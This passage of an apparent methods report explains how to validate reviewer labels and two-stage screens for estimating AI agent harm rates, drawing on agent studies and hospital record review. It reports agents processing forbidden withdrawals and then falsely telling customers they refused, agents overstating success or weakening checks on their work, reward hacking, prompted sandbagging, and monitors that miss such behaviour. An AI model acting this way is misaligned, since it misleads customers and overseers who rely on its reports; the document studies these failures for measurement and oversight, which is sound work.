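Better evidence helped only where the researchers' copies of the databases were complete. Trofimov and Novikov tested their copying method on changes they knew should appear and found that it skipped large tables, so the copies at first missed changes to shopping carts. In the final count, 51 of the 195 cases with a usable label were harmful. Seven cases had first been labelled harmless because of gaps in the copies. If all seven were in fact harmful, leaving them uncorrected would have reduced the count to 44.

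The final estimate of 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%) is based on 30 harmful recoveries among 143 confirmed partial failures. Twenty of these recoveries repeated an earlier effect, four destroyed existing data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

Restricting the estimate to confirmed cases probably makes it too low for recoveries in general. In 48 further cases with a usable label, the copies showed no trace of the first write, and 20 of the continuations (42%) were harmful, compared with 21% of the confirmed cases before weighting. Fifteen of the 20 followed writes to file, mail and payment applications, which the copies covered only partly. This gap matters because an insurer would probably care more about a wrong payment than about a wrong item in a shopping cart.

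Trofimov and Novikov list most of these limits themselves. They add that they refined the labelling guidelines after the first 40 cases, that only one person audited the labels, and that they can't estimate harm outside the shopping application with the same confidence. They also warn that the agents might have made some of the mistakes even if no code had failed. One model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied 77 of the 143 confirmed cases and did harm in 11 of them. The other models did harm in 19 of the remaining 66, so the problem isn't confined to gpt-oss-20b, but the rate could be quite different for another mix of agents.

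### Evidence absent for every reviewer: the banking agents

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether agents follow a bank's rules of conduct. The harness is the software around a language model that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and whether anything checks its actions. Huyut ran four models in each of five harnesses on the same 156 customer cases in a simulated bank, for a total of 3,120 sessions. A program checked the log of executed actions and the messages sent, and found at least one violation in 287 sessions (9.2%).

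This rate doesn't depend on annotators. Huyut also used annotators to check whether the agents told customers the truth about their actions. Two language models compared the messages with the executed actions and marked any message that claimed an action the agent had not taken or denied one that it had. They agreed on 98.4% of sessions, with a kappa of 0.84 overall and 0.73 for denials. Running the models again on 311 sessions reproduced at least 99.4% of the labels.

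Huyut then coded 100 sessions by hand without seeing the judges' labels. In one harness, called the pipeline, the bank's software verified the customer's identity before the agent received the case. Neither the first coding sheet nor the judges' first prompt showed that check, so a message that mentioned a completed identity check would have looked like a false claim to both a person and a model. Huyut corrected nine of the human codes after discovering the omission.

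Nine codes in 100 is a lot for a behaviour this rare. A separate program found explicit claims of completion without a matching action in only 0.1% of all sessions. The hand-coded sample was not typical, since at least one judge had flagged half of its sessions, but the uncorrected codes would still have greatly exaggerated how often the agents claimed work they had not done. After the correction, Huyut's kappas with the two judges on such claims were 0.75 and 0.90. These figures are reasonable for the corrected codes, but not for the original blind labelling.

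The agents much more often did something forbidden and then denied it. In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the 14-day limit, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer asked for an exception to the limit, the agent replied that the period had expired and that it couldn't process the request. Both judges found a denial of this kind in 75 of the 287 sessions with violations (26.1%). The less strict judge found one in 41.3%.

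A reviewer who read only the messages would record these sessions as correct refusals. Even if the reviewer caught every other violation, the measured rate would fall from 9.2% to 6.8%, or to about 5.4% using the higher count of denials. The text is clear, so a second reviewer of the messages would probably agree, and both would be wrong because the agent's statement is false.

Reading only the messages would also distort the comparison between harnesses. In the pipeline, the model writes its list of actions and its message to the customer in a single reply. Sometimes it corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the forbidden withdrawal. Denials accompanied 19 of the pipeline's 46 violations, so reviewing only the messages would lower its measured violation rate from 7.4% to 4.3%. The combined rate for the other four harnesses would fall less,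 from 9.7% to 7.4%.

Huyut treats the size of this effect as approximate and the whole analysis as exploratory. The customer's second message was scripted to assume a refusal, which may have led the agent to say that it had refused. Language models produced the labels, and one person checked them. Neither problem seems to change the direction of the effect in the sessions where the agent denied acting, because it did tell the customer something false about an action that had changed their account. Real customers might prompt fewer denials, though.

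Missing evidence also affects reviewers who can see the actions but not their consequences. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared two judges that used the same language model and the same definition of harm. One read the record of the session, and the other inspected the files, accounts or other parts of the environment that the agent had left behind. Among 127 real harms on which both gave a verdict:

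| | Inspecting the environment: caught | Inspecting the environment: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record: caught | 66 | 10 |
| Reading the record: missed | 33 | 18 |

The judge that read only the record missed 51 of the 127 harms, and the judge that inspected the environment caught 33 of those. Adding more readers of the record could have raised agreement without revealing many of the 33. Only the record revealed another 10 harms, including cases where the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing in the environment. Inspecting the environment also produced more false alarms. On 86 harmless sessions in one collection, it produced 14, while reading the record produced 6.

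Giving one judge both sources did not solve the problem. In the same collection, the combined judge made about half as many tool calls as the one that could only inspect the environment, and across the study it missed more harms. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend making two separate judgments and counting a session as harmful if either judge finds harm. This would have caught 109 of the 127.

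In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, code that applied fixed rules to the server's logs found 27 safety violations in the work of five models. A language model judging from the transcripts missed 12 of them, and it missed the same 12 when the researchers added the complete logs. The logs contained the evidence, but the judge didn't reliably apply the rules to such a long text.

Clear instructions can help a judge use the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the sessions of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply caught between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. Given the full session and told to check each step, the same model caught all of them and flagged none of 100 clean sessions. But it then became unreliable at judging the reply itself, catching three of four invented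 promises only once in 42 attempts. Before a company relies on reviewers given better evidence, it should plant known harms of each kind in the sessions they review and count how many they find.

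## Validating a two-stage review of agent sessions

Planted harms show what reviewers miss in the sessions they read. But when harm is rare, careful reviewers usually read only a small share of sessions. If each session in the invented example takes 15 minutes to read, reading all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, or 12.5 hours for each of the 200 harms. Real sessions can take far longer. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that one test task can use 100 million to a billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

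Researchers and companies often review agent sessions in two stages, as hospital researchers have long done with patient records. A cheap screen, such as a keyword search or a language model, flags suspicious sessions, and people or stronger models then carefully read only the flagged ones.

### How errors combine across the two stages

Suppose the screen flags 500 of the 10,000 sessions, and reviewers correctly confirm that 120 of them are harmful.

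| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The careful reading now takes 125 hours, about one for each harm found. But the other 80 harms are in sessions that nobody read.

A harmful session is counted only if it passes both stages, so the overall sensitivity is a product:

$$Se_{\text{overall}} = Se_{\text{screen}} \times Se_{\text{review}}$$

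Here $Se_{\text{review}}$ is the share of flagged harmful sessions that the reviewers confirm. With perfect reviewers, the overall sensitivity is 60% × 100%, or 60%, which is the highest this screen allows. If the reviewers missed 12 of the 120 flagged harmful sessions, it would be 60% × 90%, or 54%. Researchers need to measure $Se_{\text{review}}$ on flagged sessions, because the harms that a screen catches are probably easier to recognise than those it misses.

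Two stages do reduce false alarms, because a false alarm now requires both the screen and the reviewers to be wrong about a harmless session. The earlier annotator with 99% specificity raised 98 false alarms when reading every session, but would raise only about 4 among the 380 harmless sessions that the screen flagged. Even with perfect reviewers, however, the apparent rate is only 1.2%, so the company would estimate its expected loss at $6 million a year instead of $10 million.

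Agreement between the second-stage reviewers does not show whether the first stage missed harms. If two reviewers each mark 120 of the 500 flagged sessions harmful, with a kappa of 0.85, they disagree on about 27. Their kappa would be the same whether the unflagged sessions contained no harms or 800. Counting the unflagged sessions as agreed to be harmless would be more misleading, since it would raise observed agreement from 94.5% to 99.7% without anybody reading another session.

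Some published kappas have this limitation. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of computer-operating agents, one annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Three others then labelled the remaining 2,264 actions, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.84. The first annotator probably discarded few actions that mattered, but the kappa doesn't measure this because it covers only the actions that remained.

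A screen can also limit what reviewers look for within a session. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, scored its results by hand, but the first pass checked only for behaviours that a pattern-matching program had provisionally flagged. Later passes showed that the program had missed many cases of three behaviours. Some of those passes took place after the author had learned which agent and condition each result came from. By the end, nobody had read 53 of the 135 runs in three special tests, because no search had selected them.

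### Reading a sample of the unflagged sessions

The most direct way to look for missed harms is to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. If reviewers read $n$ of them and find $r$ harms, they can estimate the number missed as

$$\text{missed harms} = 9{,}500 \times \frac{r}{n}$$

Suppose they read 300 and find none. The formula's best single estimate is then zero, but harms could still be present. If 1% of the unflagged sessions were harmful, 300 random ones would all be harmless about 5% of the time. The sample therefore rules out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% would mean 95 missed harms. The rule of three approximates this upper limit on the rate as $3/n$ when reviewers find none in $n$ sessions. The unflagged sessions actually contain 80 harms, so the reviewers would have about an 8% chance of finding none.

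If they find two, the estimate is 63 missed harms, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 227. The screen's estimated sensitivity is then 120 / (120 + 63), or 66%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 94%. A larger sample would narrow that range considerably.

| Unflagged sessions read | Missed harms still possible if reviewers find none | A likely result with 80 missed harms | Estimate from that result (95% interval) |
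|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 285 | 1 found | 95 (2 to 517) |
| 300 | 95 | 2 found | 63 (8 to 227) |
| 1,000 | 29 | 8 found | 76 (33 to 149) |

People who search large collections of legal documents have the same problem, and call sensitivity "recall". *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve. The true recall is 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%, because samples with few missed documents push the estimate up sharply. Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to include a missed document. Reporting the confidence interval removes much of this incentive, because a small sample gives a wide interval.

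These calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every harm in the sample. When Mohl and colleagues planned their study, they assumed that people catch only 80% of violations, so they needed about 75 clean transcripts, rather than 60, to rule out a violation rate of 5%. By the same reasoning, reviewers who catch 80% of harms and find none in 300 sessions can rule out only rates above about 1.25%, so there could still be as many as 119 missed harms.

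### Stratifying by the screen's score

Many screens give each session a score and flag those above a threshold. Sessions just below the threshold are more likely to contain missed harms than lower-scoring ones, so reviewers can learn more by sampling them at a higher rate. They then have to weight the results, as with any enriched sample.

Suppose 1,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and contain 60 of the 80 missed harms, while the other 8,500 contain 20. Reading 150 from each group gives an estimate about as precise as reading 500 at random. If the reviewers find nine harms in the first sample and none in the second, the estimate is

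$$1{,}000 \times \frac{9}{150} + 8{,}500 \times \frac{0}{150} = 60$$

The low-scoring group still needs a good sample. One harm among its 150 sampled sessions would have added 57 to the estimate, and finding none is still consistent with up to about 170 harms in the group. Because the screen detected nothing suspicious in these sessions, they may also contain kinds of harm that its designers did not anticipate. Stratifying makes the estimate more precise if the score is informative, but sampling fewer low-scoring sessions makes it easier to miss unanticipated harms.

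*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used a similar design on a very small scale. For each of three language-model judges, the researchers checked four cases the judge had marked positive, three negative and three borderline, then weighted the results back to the full set. Including borderline cases was sensible because judges probably make many of their mistakes there. But even if all three negative cases were correct, up to 63% of the negative group could still have been wrong. The person checking marked two cases "can't tell" because the transcripts lacked enough evidence, and the researchers left these out of the agreement statistics.

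*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, includes a more informative check. An initial filter kept 780 bug reports and excluded 6,729. Of those it kept, 264 proved relevant. Two people independently read 600 of the excluded reports and found four that the filter should have kept. This implies that the filter missed about 45 relevant reports in total, a recall of 85%, even though it had correctly excluded 99.33% of the sample. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, about 100 missed reports and a recall of 73% are also plausible.

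### The validation steps in order

A company that wants to use a two-stage review for a harm rate can validate it as follows:

1. Freeze the codebook and the screen, including the screen's model, instructions and threshold.
2. Choose sessions for the test that nobody used to write or adjust either of them.
3. Have two reviewers label the flagged sessions independently, without seeing the screen's scores or explanations.
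4. Have them read a random sample of unflagged sessions, stratified by score if possible, and weight the results.
5. Run the whole process on known harms of each kind in the codebook.
6. Repeat the test when the agents, their tasks or the screen change.

The third and fourth steps work better combined, with flagged and unflagged sessions shuffled together. If the two groups are reviewed in separate batches, reviewers can tell which sessions the screen flagged.

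Mohl and colleagues followed most of this order. They built language-model scanners to find four kinds of flaw in tests of agents, such as tasks whose answers the agent could look up. Real flaws were rare, so they also created artificial ones for use only during development. They then froze the scanners and tested them on other transcripts. They aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each test of agents, and weighted the results to account for this sampling.

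The scanners' sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%. When GPT-5.4 looked for unclear instructions about the format of an answer, its severity grades agreed with people's at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.74, but it caught only 25% of the flaws (95% interval 13% to 51%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45% despite a lower kappa of 0.49, so choosing between these two scanners by kappa would have favored the one that missed more flaws.

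Flagging a transcript if either scanner flagged it raised sensitivity to 61%. It lowered specificity to 87%, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4 alone and 89% for Sonnet alone. That is often a good tradeoff for a first stage, because reviewers can remove the extra false alarms but never see the sessions that both scanners miss.

Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement of sensitivity needs about 100 verified positives, which would give an interval of roughly 8.5 percentage points either way if the true sensitivity were 85%. If 10% of transcripts were positive, finding 100 would require reading about 1,000 random transcripts, or 5,000 at the invented company's rate of 2%. The researchers struggled to reach 100 even with extra flagged transcripts, so many of their intervals are wide.

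Their reviewers could also see the scanners' outputs while grading the test set. This let them find flaws they might otherwise have overlooked, but it probably swayed their judgments, as suggested labels did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers not see the scanner's outputs or know what results the researcher expects. A compromise is to record blind labels first, let reviewers revise them after seeing the scanner's evidence, and keep both sets.

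Dubois and colleagues also advise researchers to revalidate the whole setup when they change the scanner's model, since different models can respond differently to the same instructions. New agents can cause the same problem even if the screen stays the same. When they searched for refusals using a few typical phrases, Dubois and colleagues missed clear cases because models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations. A harm screen that relies on an agent's wording could likewise miss more cases after the agent is updated, which would lower the company's measured harm rate.

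### Why known harms can be too easy to find

Known harms are useful for testing the screen because reviewers don't have to read thousands of sessions to find them. Researchers can plant a harm in a session, instruct an agent to misbehave or collect past incidents. A screen that misses many of these harms needs improvement, but one that catches nearly all of them may still miss many harms in ordinary use.

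One reason is that people tend to create clear examples. Someone who has just written the codebook will probably plant harms that fit it neatly, and the screen may have been trained on the same definitions. Suppose the invented screen catches 45 of 50 planted harms (90%) but only 60% of real ones. A company that relied on the 90% figure would estimate from its 120 confirmed harms that there were about 133 in total, when there were actually 200.

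METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested monitors on prompted and naturally occurring behaviour. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 agent sessions from software and research tasks. METR was looking for behaviour that could distort its evaluations, mainly reward hacking (exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging while flagging 5% of benign sessions.

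METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it mostly used sessions in which it had told a model to sandbag. It then edited the model's recorded reasoning to remove references to the instruction. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging might be much subtler or leave no trace in a transcript. Its monitors may therefore be less accurate in practice than they were on MALT.

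The reward-hacking examples were natural, but they have a different bias. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and people then checked them. The test therefore excludes behaviour that all of these searches missed, which is probably also harder for monitors to detect. Using other methods, METR also found a few obvious cases that its monitors had missed.

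People reviewed every session in MALT with a positive label and 1,014 benign ones, so it is a much better test set than a collection of unchecked flags. The remaining 8,229 sessions were presumed benign, but METR estimates from the reviewed sessions that about 6% of these presumptions are wrong. That would be about 490 sessions, nearly three times the 171 unprompted sessions with a confirmed behaviour. METR sensibly reports its monitors' results only on the reviewed sessions, and says that the frequency of labels in MALT does not meaningfully measure how often the behaviours occur.

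Even a monitor as good as METR's best would leave the second stage many sessions to review. With 87% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, it would correctly flag 174 of the company's 10,000 sessions and wrongly flag 490.

### Checks that concentrate on false alarms

Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened checks on its work without permission. A language model judged each session using detailed instructions. In the public part of the data, the model found severe overstatement in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%.

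While developing the instructions, the researchers ran them on 100 random sessions and checked some of the severe flags by hand. They also compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled sessions. A model from another company then argued against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. This focus on false alarms was reasonable because, if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions as severe, those errors could account for half of a 1.9% rate.

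The checks provide much less evidence about missed cases. At these rates, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, and a second model that sees only severe flags can remove cases but not add any. Transluce reports no estimate of the judge's sensitivity. If it were 60%, as in the invented example, and there were no false alarms, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of 3.2%. The researchers found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements because the whole session had to be checked. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, so the rate could be quite different among other users.

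*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about an automatic evaluator. Its system, AutoElicit, rewrites ordinary requests to computer-operating agents until an agent does something harmful that the user did not ask for. Three annotators checked 166 runs that the evaluator had flagged and confirmed 79.5% by majority vote, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.453. Jones and colleagues call the 79.5% a true positive rate, which usually means sensitivity, but they calculated it from flagged runs alone, so it is precision, the share of flags that were correct.

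The annotators rejected 5 of 44 flags for high or critical harms (11%) and 13 of 42 for minimal or low ones (31%). Precision by severity matters for a risk estimate because a false alarm about a critical harm adds more to the expected loss than one about a minor harm.

Jones and colleagues also had three annotators check 50 runs that the evaluator had called harmless, one for each task in one part of the collection. The annotators found one missed harm, and Jones and colleagues conclude from this 98% "true negative rate" that the evaluator has high recall. That conclusion needs more support. The screen in the invented example would score 99.2% on the same measure, because 9,420 of its 9,500 unflagged sessions are harmless, yet it misses 40% of all harms. AutoElicit provokes harm far more often than ordinary use does, so a 2% error rate among its unflagged runs would reduce recall less. But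 one miss in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10.6%, and the annotators knew that the evaluator had called these runs harmless.

### Checks that found many missed cases

A screen that finds no problems can be uninformative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic gate meant to stop a faulty agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A two-stage review that relied on this gate would have sent its reviewers no conversations. No later statistical correction could have recovered the defect rate from the gate's results, because they were the same for every conversation.

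The language model inside the system had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or cart contents. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes caused a failure. Testing only the model's judgment would have missed this fault. To find it, a company would have to put known harms through the whole system and check that they reach a reviewer.

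Zhang and colleagues also had two annotators label 80 conversations independently, without seeing the model's scores. They agreed on 72, with a kappa of 0.61. One marked 15 conversations defective and the other marked 9, including 8 of the same ones. The researchers attribute seven of the eight disagreements to one annotator missing a real defect. If people reading unflagged sessions caught only 8 of every 15 harms, finding none in 300 sessions could still mean as many as about 178 missed harms, instead of 95. A deleted database is probably easier to notice than a mistake in an order, but reviewers of unflagged sessions expect to find nothing and may read less carefully.

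The main result, the 23 defects, still depends largely on one analyst, who reviewed conversations other than the 80 that two people labelled. Zhang and colleagues also generated the conversations to include many situations that the gate handled badly. The study therefore shows that a gate can fail completely but can't show how often this agent makes mistakes with real customers.

The invented example closely resembles a real study of published incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified failures between people and AI agents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases using product names, tags and title words, then screened 950 candidates and kept 695. Two researchers independently screened 50 of the candidates, with a kappa of 0.85, the same as the invented reviewers'.

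They then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not retrieved and found 23 relevant incidents, or 8.2%. At that rate, the 2,775 records would contain about 228 missed incidents (range roughly 150 to 330). The search had therefore found about 75% of the relevant incidents in the databases, a figure that could not be calculated from the kappa.

Wang and colleagues used the sample to check whether their classification was complete. All 23 missed incidents fitted its existing categories, which is good evidence that it covers the common kinds of failure. They did not adjust the total of 695, and had less reason to because they were not estimating a rate. An analyst using their collection to count incidents would have to add the missing ones, and would still know nothing about failures that nobody reported to either database.

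## What hospital record review shows about two-stage harm labels

For more than thirty years, hospital researchers have used two-stage reviews to estimate how many patients medical care injures in a state or country. They have also repeated these reviews often enough to show how much the results depend on the reviewers.

### The Harvard method and the Global Trigger Tool

The Harvard Medical Practice Study was the model for later reviews of hospital records. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) looked for adverse events in a random sample of 31,429 records from the 2.7 million patients New York hospitals discharged in 1984. They defined an adverse event as an injury that came from medical care rather than illness and that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

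1. Nurses and medical-records analysts screened each record against a list of criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating room.
2. Two physicians independently read each flagged record and scored, on a six-point scale, their confidence that medical care had caused an injury.
3. They also judged whether the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of physicians in their community.
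4. A supervising physician resolved disagreements about whether an adverse event had occurred.
5. The researchers counted an adverse event if the average score was at least 4, which meant "more likely than not".

The screen flagged 7,817 of the 30,195 records that the staff managed to review, and the physicians found 1,278 adverse events. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospitalisations involved an adverse event (95% interval 3.2% to 4.2%) and that 27.6% of these events were due to negligence. They estimated that the whole state had 98,609 adverse events in a year, of which 13,451 contributed to a death. They warned against comparing these deaths with deaths in car accidents, because many of the patients were already very ill and nobody had estimated how much longer they would have lived.

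To test the screening, a supervisor rescreened 1% of the records on a blank form. If the supervisor's answers were correct, the first screening had a sensitivity of 89%. This figure measures how well the staff applied the criteria. The supervisor would also have missed any injury that met none of the criteria, and no physician read the 22,378 unflagged records.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, introduced the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 as a faster method. Two reviewers, usually nurses, independently spend up to 20 minutes checking each record for about 50 "triggers", such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. They investigate any triggers they find and compare their conclusions, and a physician makes the final decision. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review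 in which only 27% of studies using the tool followed the recommended procedure.

The two methods also define harm differently. According to Griffey and colleagues, the Trigger Tool excludes harms from care that staff failed to give, while the Harvard method includes them but excludes minor injuries. For example, if a doctor diagnoses sepsis but forgets the antibiotics, the resulting harm could count only under the Harvard method, while a rash that needed only an antihistamine could count only under the Trigger Tool.

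Reading hospital records finds far more harm than waiting for reports. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three methods on 795 records from three hospitals. The Trigger Tool found 354 adverse events, a set of government safety indicators found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. A company that counted only the agent accidents its users reported could similarly undercount them.

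### How the rate depends on the reviewers

At two hospitals, a second team reviewed all the records that the New York screen had flagged. The last two rows of the table show what share of these 318 records would count as harmful under two rules for combining the reviews.

| | Adverse event | Negligent adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews found one | 35 | 4 |
| Only one review found one | 34 | 21 |
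| Neither review found one | 249 | 293 |
| Observed agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Rate if both reviews must agree | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Rate if one review is enough | 21.7% | 7.9% |

Brennan and colleagues thought their overall estimates were accurate despite some unreliable judgments, because the two reviews found similar numbers of adverse events (48 and 56) and of negligent ones (13 and 16). But two teams with the same error rates will report similar totals, however large those rates are. If the teams' errors were independent, a kappa of 0.24 is compatible with a true rate of negligent injury among these records anywhere from 1.1% to 16.5%.

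Thomas, Studdert and Brennan (2002), in *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, arranged three independent reviews of 500 records of hospitalisations in Utah and Colorado in 1992. Agreement was lower than in New York, where only two teams took part in the test. Kappas between the sets of reviews were 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, with 95% intervals from 0.30 to 0.51, and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events, with intervals from 0.05 to 0.37. The estimated rates of both kinds of event varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be.

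This mattered for national policy because the US Institute of Medicine had relied on such reviews when it estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the count of errors fell when the researchers required three highly confident reviewers instead of one. Depending on the rule, the estimate of annual deaths could range from 50% below the Institute's figure to 30% above it. For the lower figure of 44,000, that range is 22,000 to about 57,000 deaths.

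Agreement between reviewers cannot show which rule is right. Requiring three confident reviewers removes false alarms, but it also discards real injuries that left little evidence in the record. Researchers have chosen very different thresholds. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a 2008 review, covers eight two-stage studies with 74,485 records. Four of the studies counted an injury when the physician's confidence was 4 or more on the six-point scale, but two required only a score of 2 or more, where 2 means slight evidence that medical care was the cause.

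Reviewers agree even less about whether an adverse event was preventable than about whether one occurred. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital's committee reviewed 50 records of deceased patients a second time without access to its earlier conclusions. It found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, with 22 records in both groups, for a kappa of 0.64. But it judged 17 of the 25 preventable in the first round and only 11 of the 28 in the second, and kappa for preventability was 0.32. Klein and colleagues suspect this was because "preventable" lacked a clear definition.

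### Whether more reviewers help

In *Measurement of patient safety*, Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues pooled the results of 24 studies and found an average kappa of 0.65 for the Trigger Tool and 0.55 for the Harvard method. Agreement was higher in studies with no more than five reviewers. A small group may learn to apply the definitions more accurately, or its members may pick up each other's habits, and either would raise kappa. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no studies of either method's validity and suggested comparing each method's results with autopsies, clinical registries or direct observation of care.

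Researchers in the Dutch national study of adverse events tried to improve agreement by assigning two physicians to each record instead of one, and having them reach a consensus if they disagreed. They measured agreement between the physicians in each pair and between different pairs. *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (2010) reports that agreement did not improve. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier American study with a similar result, in which discussion raised the overall kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. Two physicians who discuss a case will usually end up agreeing with each other, but another pair may reach a different answer.

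Some researchers still present consensus as a gain in reliability. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement* (2026), a second reviewer checked 35 records, about 1% of the total, with a kappa of 0.59. The researchers then reported that consensus had increased agreement to 100%. The other 99% of the records had no such discussion, so only the kappa of 0.59 is evidence of how reliable their labels are.

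Combining independent judgments is more promising. In *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) used Bayesian statistics to update the probability of an adverse event with each reviewer's answer. They found that relying on one reviewer tended to overestimate harm and that using several was more accurate.

A larger study shows why one reviewer is not enough. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 physicians to judge the same 319 case reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. One physician blamed medical care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and the 30 physicians did not unanimously call any case an adverse event. Neither experience with reviewing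 records nor years since medical school explained the differences.

Forster and colleagues used a latent-class model to estimate that about 47% of the cases were adverse events and that the average physician had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 83%. They concluded that at least three physicians must review a case, and all three must call it an adverse event, before it is 95% certain to be one.

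That rule would fail for rarer harms. Each "yes" from such a reviewer multiplies the odds of harm by 0.64/0.17, or about 3.8, so three multiply them by about 53. In the invented example, a unanimous "yes" from three such reviewers would be right 94% of the time among the 500 flagged sessions, of which 24% are harmful, but only 31% of the time among the 9,500 unflagged sessions, of which 0.8% are harmful. Reviewers of unflagged sessions therefore need much better specificity than these physicians had, or direct evidence such as a database, to confirm the few harms they find.

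These calculations also assume that reviewers' errors are independent. In one case, 14 physicians saw an adverse event and 16 did not, yet Forster and colleagues' model gives a probability above 99% that it was one. That estimate could be badly wrong if the 14 shared a mistaken belief about what a drug can do.

### Studies that read unflagged records

In *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025) reviewed 100 hospital studies and found that 66 gave no figures for how well their triggers predicted harm. Researchers who had reviewers read unflagged records could estimate both sensitivity and specificity.

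| Screen | Unflagged records read | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in discharge summaries | A random sample | 69% | 48% |
| Harvard criteria, deceased patients | 50 | 92% | 58% |
| Triggers for harm from antifungal drugs | All 164 | 97% | 47% |

The first row comes from *Electronically screening discharge summaries for adverse medical events* (2003). A program searched the summaries of 424 hospital admissions for words that might indicate harm and flagged 251. Two physicians then read the full records of the flagged patients and confirmed 131 adverse events. A sensitivity of 69% implies that the program missed about 59 more. The rate would be 31% counting only the confirmed events and about 45% including the missed ones. The program flagged 69% of admissions with an adverse event and 52% of those without, so a flag was only weak evidence of harm.

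The second row comes from *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019), in which a hospital committee read 50 records that nurses had flagged in earlier years and 50 that they had not. The committee found adverse events in 7 of the unflagged records. The nurses also screened all 100 again without seeing the earlier results, and flagged 20 of the 50 they had first left unflagged, including 5 of the 7 with adverse events. So five of the seven misses happened because a nurse had overlooked a sign on the list, and the other two because the list was inadequate. A program that applies fixed rules to agent sessions won't overlook a match as a tired nurse might, but it will miss every harm that its rules don't cover.

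Klein and colleagues give a 95% interval of 90.1% to 94.2% for the sensitivity. This is much too narrow, since an interval of that width would require more than 600 observed adverse events and the committee read only 100 records. The interval seems to come from scaling the results up to all 2,182 deaths and then treating the scaled numbers as observations.

*Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2024) provides the firmest estimate because the researchers examined every unflagged record. The trigger screen caught 138 of 142 harmed patients but also flagged 178 who had not been harmed, so kappa between the screen and the final judgment was only 0.33. That kappa is poor for a final label but acceptable for a first stage.

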